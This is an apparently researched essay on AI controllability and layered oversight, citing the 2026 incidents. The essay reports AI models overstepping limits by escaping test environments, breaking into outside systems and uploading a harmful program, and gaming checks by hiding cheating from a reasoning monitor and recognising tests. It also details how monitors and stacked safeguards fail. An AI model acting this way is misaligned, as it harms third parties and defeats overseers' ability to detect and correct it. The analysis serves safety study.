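A good safety record with aircraft is therefore only weak evidence that anyone could control the wider effects of a technology that transforms the planet. People do control some of these effects. For example, governments curbed the damage that refrigerators did to the ozone layer, even though the refrigerators worked as their makers intended. But controlling such effects is harder and slower than keeping a jet in the air, and success with one side effect doesn't show that people could manage thousands at once.

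Petillo also expresses the main difficulty as a formula. If *x* is an AI's capability and *y* is its effect on the world, with positive values good and negative ones bad, then

*y* = *x*ᵃ − *x*ᵇ

The exponent *a* sets how fast the control system's power grows with capability, and *b* sets how fast the number of things it has to control grows. The difference between the two quantities is *y*. Suppose *a* is 2 and *b* is 3. At a capability of one half, *y* is slightly positive. At 2 it is 4 − 8 = −4, and at 10 it is 100 − 1,000 = −900. If the exponents were swapped, *y* would be 900 at a capability of 10, and more capability would make things better.

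The argument depends on whether *b* is larger than *a*, and Petillo says he isn't sure how to prove that it is. Even if it is, the formula doesn't show when control would fail. Suppose control starts a thousand times stronger than it needs to be, so that *y* = 1,000*x*² − *x*³. Then *y* stays positive until the capability, *x*, reaches 1,000. An AI might never need to reach that level to be useful, or to prevent others from building a more dangerous one.

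### Objections and answers

Readers of the theory mostly disagree with the fifth claim, that more control is necessary than is possible. Petillo writes that proving it is beyond the scope of his post. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, Ellen replied that people may fail to recognise a proof in an unfamiliar language, and that they first need to understand the shape of the argument, which had taken long conversations with the few who managed it. Ellen may be right, since important proofs have sometimes taken years to win acceptance, but others cannot tell whether this proof is difficult or mistaken until somebody publishes it in a form they can check.

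A commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* accepts that some errors are inevitable but denies that small ones must add up to disaster. The commenter argues that people run many complicated systems with very low failure rates, and that a superintelligence could devote more effort to backups and corrections. Ellen agrees about existing engineering but replies that backups work well in aircraft because the code does not keep changing, whereas a learning machine constantly acquires new code and parts. He adds that a more intelligent machine has more components, and that the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of components.

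Landry argues that control fails wherever nobody thought to look, and cites the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. After two fatal crashes, the company and its regulator had strong reasons to be careful, yet in January 2024 a panel blew out of one of these aircraft in flight because workers had left out its bolts. The example also supports the other side, because the error got past several checks but did not grow. Nobody died, regulators grounded similar aircraft within a day, and investigators found the cause within weeks.

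Another reply is that selection might eventually defeat any safeguard, but this takes time, and a machine that protected humanity for a thousand years would still be worth having. It might even finish its work in 20 years and then destroy itself. One critic suggests that such a machine could run many independent monitors that vote on repairs, or divide itself into a hundred parts that must all agree before it acts. If only one part learned at a time, the others could replace it when its proposals became dangerous. Landry responds that this adds more and more assumptions. Some part might prefer to survive, and a more powerful machine needs a more powerful control system, which can make bigger mistakes.

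A short calculation shows what selection would have to overcome. Suppose an unwanted variant multiplies by 1 + *s* in each generation of machines, and safeguards remove a share *c* of its copies. It spreads only if (1 + *s*)(1 − *c*) is greater than 1, so the safeguards win whenever

*c* > 1 − 1/(1 + *s*)

This threshold has the same form as the vaccination threshold for smallpox. If the variant has a 10% advantage, safeguards can stop it from spreading by catching just over 9% of its copies in every generation. If the variant doubles every generation, they must catch more than half.

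Ellen points out that safeguards also select which variants multiply, because they leave behind the ones they miss. For those variants, *c* may be close to zero. Comparing each copy with the original would catch accidental changes, but a learning machine is supposed to change, and the comparison cannot show whether what it learned is useful or dangerous.

Something like this happened when the biologist Charles Ofria was running a population of small self-copying programs and wanted to remove any mutation that made them copy faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted the faster ones. The programs evolved to recognise the test and stop copying during it, then copied quickly once they were back in the main population. When he made the test look like the main environment, they evolved a partial way around that too. Selection produced both workarounds without any intelligence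 behind it. He succeeded when he measured the thing he cared about directly, by tracking copying speed in the main population and deleting any program that outpaced its ancestors. Effects on a whole planet are much harder to measure than copying speed.

Critics also object that, by the theory's reasoning, humanity should be certain to destroy life on Earth even without AI. People cannot foresee all the effects of their actions either, and competition favours people and companies that grow. Petillo replies that people, unlike machines, depend on the living world, so damage to it eventually hurts them and gives them a reason to stop.

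That difference is real, but it may not be enough to save the argument. Dependence has not stopped people from wiping out many species they could do without. A machine's goals could also restrain it, and its designers could make it dependent on people, for example by having it shut down if people are harmed. Landry and Ellen would say that selection eventually removes any such restraint, but that restates their fifth claim and so cannot be evidence for it.

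If people can work out that a well-meaning machine would turn dangerous, the machine could presumably work it out too and shut itself down in time. Landry objects that this assumes the machine stays well-meaning long enough to act and has no other goal strong enough to keep it running. His objection is fair, but the theory also has to explain why the machine would change before noticing that it was going to.

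Landry also relies on theorems about programs in general, such as Rice's theorem. These theorems leave room for proofs about particular designs, and they concern only what anyone can know in advance. A system that nobody can predict might still remain safe, so a limit on prediction cannot by itself show that disaster is certain.

### What a proof or a measurement would need to show

Ellen says that an impossibility proof must define control, the machinery and safety exactly, and then derive a contradiction. It would have to cover every possible design for a self-sufficient machine, including ones that learn slowly, keep some parts fixed or stay small. For each design, it would have to show that some harmful variant arises, multiplies faster than any safeguard could remove it, and does fatal damage within a stated time. Most of the disagreement would then probably be about whether the definitions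 fit real mines, factories and forests.

Refuting the theory is easier in principle, because a single design that provably stays safe would be enough, but nobody has produced one either.

Researchers could measure a small part of the problem now by running populations of programs that learn and copy themselves on isolated computers. They could record how fast unwanted variants multiply and what share of them the safeguards catch, then repeat the experiment with ten times and a hundred times as many parts. If the share that safeguards need to catch kept rising above the share they do catch, however much the researchers improved the safeguards, Landry and Ellen would have their first direct evidence. If the safeguards kept up, the fifth claim would look less likely, although the experiment would not test physical effects such as warming rivers or killing plants.

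## Several layers of oversight instead of complete control

No single safeguard for AI comes close to complete control. Proofs cover narrow properties, registers have gaps and monitors miss things. Layered oversight puts several imperfect safeguards in a row, so that a failure must get past all of them to do harm. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear power stations use the same approach to guard against human error and worn-out parts. How well layered oversight works depends mostly on whether the safeguards fail for separate reasons.

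### Slices with holes

James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents, compared safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, one behind another. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes his model as one in which the holes in the slices open and close at random, and harm occurs only when they all line up. In a hospital, a wrong dose may have to get past the doctor who prescribes it, the pharmacist who prepares it and the nurse who gives it.

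Reason used "active failures" for mistakes by people doing the work and "latent failures" for older faults in management or design, according to *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*. If a manager buys two drugs in nearly identical bottles and a nurse later picks up the wrong one, the purchase is the latent failure and the nurse's mistake is the active one. The latent failure may do no harm for years, and punishing the nurse does not correct it.

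Picturing oversight as a row of barriers can also mislead. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* classes this picture as a chain-of-events model and says that the model investigators start from influences what they find. Someone who expects a row of barriers will look for the one that failed and probably recommend adding another, even if the trouble came from how two barriers affected each other.

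### One cause, five failures

Suppose five safeguards each miss 10% of failures, and a miss by one makes a miss by the others no more likely. The share that gets past all five is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. Now suppose that in 1% of cases something defeats all five at once, such as a power cut that switches them all off. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The share that gets through is then

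0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.01

or about 1 in 100, which is a thousand times as many. The table shows what happens with other numbers of safeguards, each of which still misses 10% when the common cause is absent:

| Safeguards | How often a common cause defeats them all | Failures that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Never | 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | Never | 1 in 100 |
| 5 | 1% of cases | About 1 in 100 |
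| 10 | 1% of cases | About 1 in 100 |
| 5 | 0.1% of cases | About 1 in 1,000 |

Two independent safeguards work as well as ten that share a weakness. Increasing the number of safeguards from five to ten makes no visible difference while the same cause can make them all fail, but if that cause occurs a tenth as often, the whole system fails about a tenth as often.

Testing the safeguards one at a time would hardly reveal the problem, because the common cause raises each one's miss rate only from 10% to 10.9%. A tester who multiplied the five miss rates together would expect about 1 failure in 65,000 to get past all the safeguards, when the true figure is 1 in 100.

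Even at the lower rate, five independent safeguards would let through 10,000 of a billion harmful actions, and safeguards with the common cause would let through 10 million. Most actions are harmless, though. If agents take a billion actions a day and 1,000 of them are harmful, as in the earlier monitoring example, independent safeguards let one through every hundred days, compared with ten a day for safeguards with the common cause.

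It is easy to overlook a single cause that could disable several layers at once. The DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems for moving its control surfaces, so that it could lose one or two and still fly. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the debris disabled all three. The crew had no procedure for this because the designers had thought it practically impossible. The crew steered by varying the thrust of the other two engines, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing.

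The arithmetic also holds only if failures are random, but an attacker searches for weaknesses. Someone who can only guess needs about 100,000 attempts to get past five independent safeguards. If he can tell which safeguard stopped him, and can reuse what worked on the earlier ones, he needs about ten attempts for each, or about 50 in all. In 2025 Ian McKenzie and colleagues attacked a test system's filters in stages like this and got 71% of a set of harmful requests through.

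### Whether accidents are normal

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that no number of safeguards can prevent serious accidents in systems with two features. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot see at the time. The second is tight coupling, which means that one event follows another so fast that people have little chance to step in. Perrow called accidents in such systems normal because they are inherent in the design, even if they are rare.

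Perrow's main case was the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open in 1979 and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Thinking that the reactor had too much water, they cut the supply, and part of the core melted.

He also thought nobody could organise such a plant properly, because the people on the spot need freedom to work out what is going on in a complex system, but must also obey a central plan instantly when the system is tightly coupled.

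In the 1980s, Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that seemed to manage both, which researchers call high-reliability organisations. On an American aircraft carrier, officers normally give the orders, but anyone on the flight deck, whatever their rank, can stop a landing if they see danger. Crews train constantly, check one another's work and report their own mistakes. One sailor received a commendation for reporting that he had lost a tool on deck, even though his report forced the aircraft in the air to land elsewhere.

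The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views on the American nuclear arsenal, which has never had an accidental nuclear explosion and so looked like a success for high reliability. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he described many near misses, some of which the safeguards caused. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

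Sagan thought the evidence favoured Perrow. But Perrow's theory is hard to refute, because a system that goes decades without a disaster may not have had its accident yet. The Berkeley researchers' findings also have a weakness, because they come from organisations with plenty of money, long practice and fairly stable technology, and other organisations may not be able to copy them.

### What makes flying safe

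Perrow classed airliners as complex and tightly coupled, so they are a good test of his theory. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated that a passenger's risk of dying in an accident or attack fell 39-fold, from 1 in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. In 2024 the International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights, about one in 5.8 million. Accidents still happen, as Perrow said they must, but his theory gives no reason to expect their rate to fall so far.

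Engineers certify an aircraft design before it carries passengers, mechanics inspect each aircraft, and two pilots check each other. Air traffic controllers keep flights apart, and if they fail, a collision alarm tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The alarm relies on signals between the two aircraft rather than on the controller, so it can still work when the controller makes a mistake. After an accident, investigators publish what they find. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them.

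These layers can interfere with one another. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, an air traffic controller told a Russian crew to descend while their collision alarm was signalling them to climb. They followed the controller. The crew of the other plane followed their own alarm and also descended, and the planes collided, killing 71 people. A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision over Japan the year before, but the international rules did not make clear that pilots must follow the alarm until after Überlingen.

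*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) divides the places where people can control AI into ten layers, from computer hardware through training and behaviour to law and society, and argues that researchers seldom study how controls in different layers interact. Badly prepared training data, for instance, could undermine a good filter on a model's answers. Controls also interacted in OpenAI's experiment with monitoring reasoning, where training a model to avoid alarms taught it to hide its cheating from the monitor.

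### Why AI is harder

*Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations* reports that accidents in different industries have similar causes. If so, AI developers can learn a lot from airlines, although the developers have several disadvantages.

AI changes much faster than aircraft do. The Boeing 737 has been in service since 1968, so its makers and pilots have had decades to learn how it behaves. Anthropic already had two newer models to compare while it was still investigating what its model Claude Mythos 5 had done in a cybersecurity test. In an imitation of that test, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, against 31% and 33% for the newer models. The test was designed to provoke such actions, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. But they show how much behavior can change from one model to the next, for better or worse.

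Every copy of an AI model has the same flaws, just as every Boeing 737 MAX had the same faulty software, which contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Regulators grounded all the aircraft within days of the second crash, but nobody can shut down every copy of an open-weight model.

Separately written programs can also fail together. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 people wrote a program from the same description without consulting one another. In a million tests, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. An AI monitor may be even less independent of the AI it checks, because a few suppliers provide most leading models and agents copy one another's cheating.

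Aviation has some adversaries, such as hijackers, but aircraft parts cannot deliberately evade inspection. An AI system might look for gaps in an inspection, and people who want to misuse AI certainly do.

Finally, AI lacks a long accident record. Airlines operate 40 million flights a year, so they can detect a danger that appears once in several million. Much of what people learn about an AI model may be out of date by the time they have comparable experience with it.

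### One misunderstanding and several layers

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's systems. In the four break-ins that Anthropic had disclosed by September, Claude had not needed to escape, because the test machines already had internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests. Both companies believed that the machines had no such access.

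The belief that the tests were isolated weakened several layers of oversight at once. Anthropic runs such tests without the filters that normally block cyberattacks to measure what a model can do, which is safe only if the model is isolated. Nobody was watching the logs live. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, which gave it a reason to treat real companies as part of a simulation. Irregular had built the tests in all four cases.

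More layers of oversight would have helped. Anthropic ran its ordinary safeguards on the records of the first three incidents and found that the filters it uses for the public would have blocked all three. A separate check, which it uses when Claude writes software unsupervised, would have blocked two of them.

Another monitor, which reviews records afterwards, did worse, flagging only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. It accepted the faulty reasoning the model wrote during its attack, which held that nothing was real. When Anthropic hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Since reading the reasoning helped the monitor in OpenAI's experiment, a developer might do well to run two monitors, one that reads it and one that doesn't.

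Layers outside Anthropic had mixed results. Testing before release gave no warning of behaviour this bad. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. A public software library automatically removed a harmful program that Mythos 5 had uploaded, but by then it had been available for about an hour and had run on 15 systems.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had dismissed good evidence that they were not in a simulation and had acted recklessly. Both accounts can be true. An investigator who stopped at the open connection would have closed it without addressing the models' recklessness.

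Isolation offers no protection when testers choose to give a model internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, which the UK AI Security Institute disclosed on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

### The layers in December 2026

Developers' own safeguards are the only layer that can stop an AI system within seconds. They include filters, live monitors, limits on what an agent can access, and training a model to refuse harmful tasks. Anthropic has added monitors that block attempts to leave a test environment, and reports that these monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in these incidents. Such safeguards don't protect anyone from a copied model whose operator has removed them.

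Outside testers can find dangers that a developer has missed or played down, but they usually cannot stop a release. How much they find depends on what they are allowed to see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR, the three reviewers' organisation, has since gained much wider access.

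State laws add public plans, deadlines for reports and, eventually, audits. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time will be the first to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

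Incident reports help others avoid similar incidents, as accident reports do in aviation, but a developer cannot report what it has not noticed. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when an incident is discovered, so it would not have shortened the seven months in which nobody looked at the January break-in. California also defines critical incidents largely by deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, so a break-in that hurts nobody may not count.

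The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is itself a plan for layered oversight. The leaders of six companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed it with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
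- an outside auditor who does the same
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all of this and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. There is no stated deadline for the auditors to finish. The board committees "will aim" to meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

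These four layers are less independent than they look. The company pays the auditor and employs the internal team, and all four layers may rely on the same records. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, and an auditor who had only that search's results would have missed them too. Warnings are also useless if managers ignore them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems.

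A government body could be more independent of the companies. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The federal government already had a voluntary process for reviewing advanced models, but a September letter published by ARI (2026) criticized it for being confidential. Outsiders cannot judge how well the process works if it is confidential.

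International oversight is weaker still. On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His appeal provides no oversight unless governments act on it.

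### An error that nobody can repair

Airlines became safe partly by studying crashes and changing the rules afterwards. Yampolskiy objects that partial safety is worthless when humanity's existence is at stake, because after one failure nobody would be left to learn from it. If he is right, layers of oversight would work for errors like wrong refunds and stolen passwords, but not for one that could wipe out humanity.

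The overall risk depends heavily on how many chances an AI system gets. Suppose that AI systems attempt something irreversible ten times a year for a century. If safeguards let through 1 attempt in 100,000, the chance that any of the thousand attempts succeeds is about 1%. If a common cause raises the rate to 1 in 100, success is practically certain. A 1% risk of catastrophe is still grave, but lowering the risk from near certainty to 1% is worthwhile. However, nobody can check beforehand which rate applies, because testing the safeguards separately gives almost the same results in both cases.

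Layers of safeguards have prevented an irreversible disaster. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps that should happen only in a deliberate attack. An engineer at a nuclear weapons laboratory later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. An AI system, unlike the bomb, might try to get around its safeguards.

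People can also learn from near misses. The break-ins of 2026 did limited harm and led Anthropic to add monitors and tests. An AI system that waited to act until it was likely to succeed would give far fewer warnings. It might also pass the developer's tests, the outside tests and the audit because it could recognise all of them.

Reducing the number of dangerous situations may therefore prevent more irreparable harm than adding a sixth safeguard. Perrow wanted to keep improving aviation but abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, because he thought their worst accidents were unavoidable and intolerable. Ellen reaches a similar conclusion about self-sufficient machines. Less drastic steps include leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data, or keeping AI away from systems where one mistake could cause irreversible harm. Anthropic supports coordinating the pace of AI development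 in a verifiable way, so that safety research has time to catch up. That would require competitors to agree, and neither the White House accord nor the Paris Call commits anyone to slowing down.
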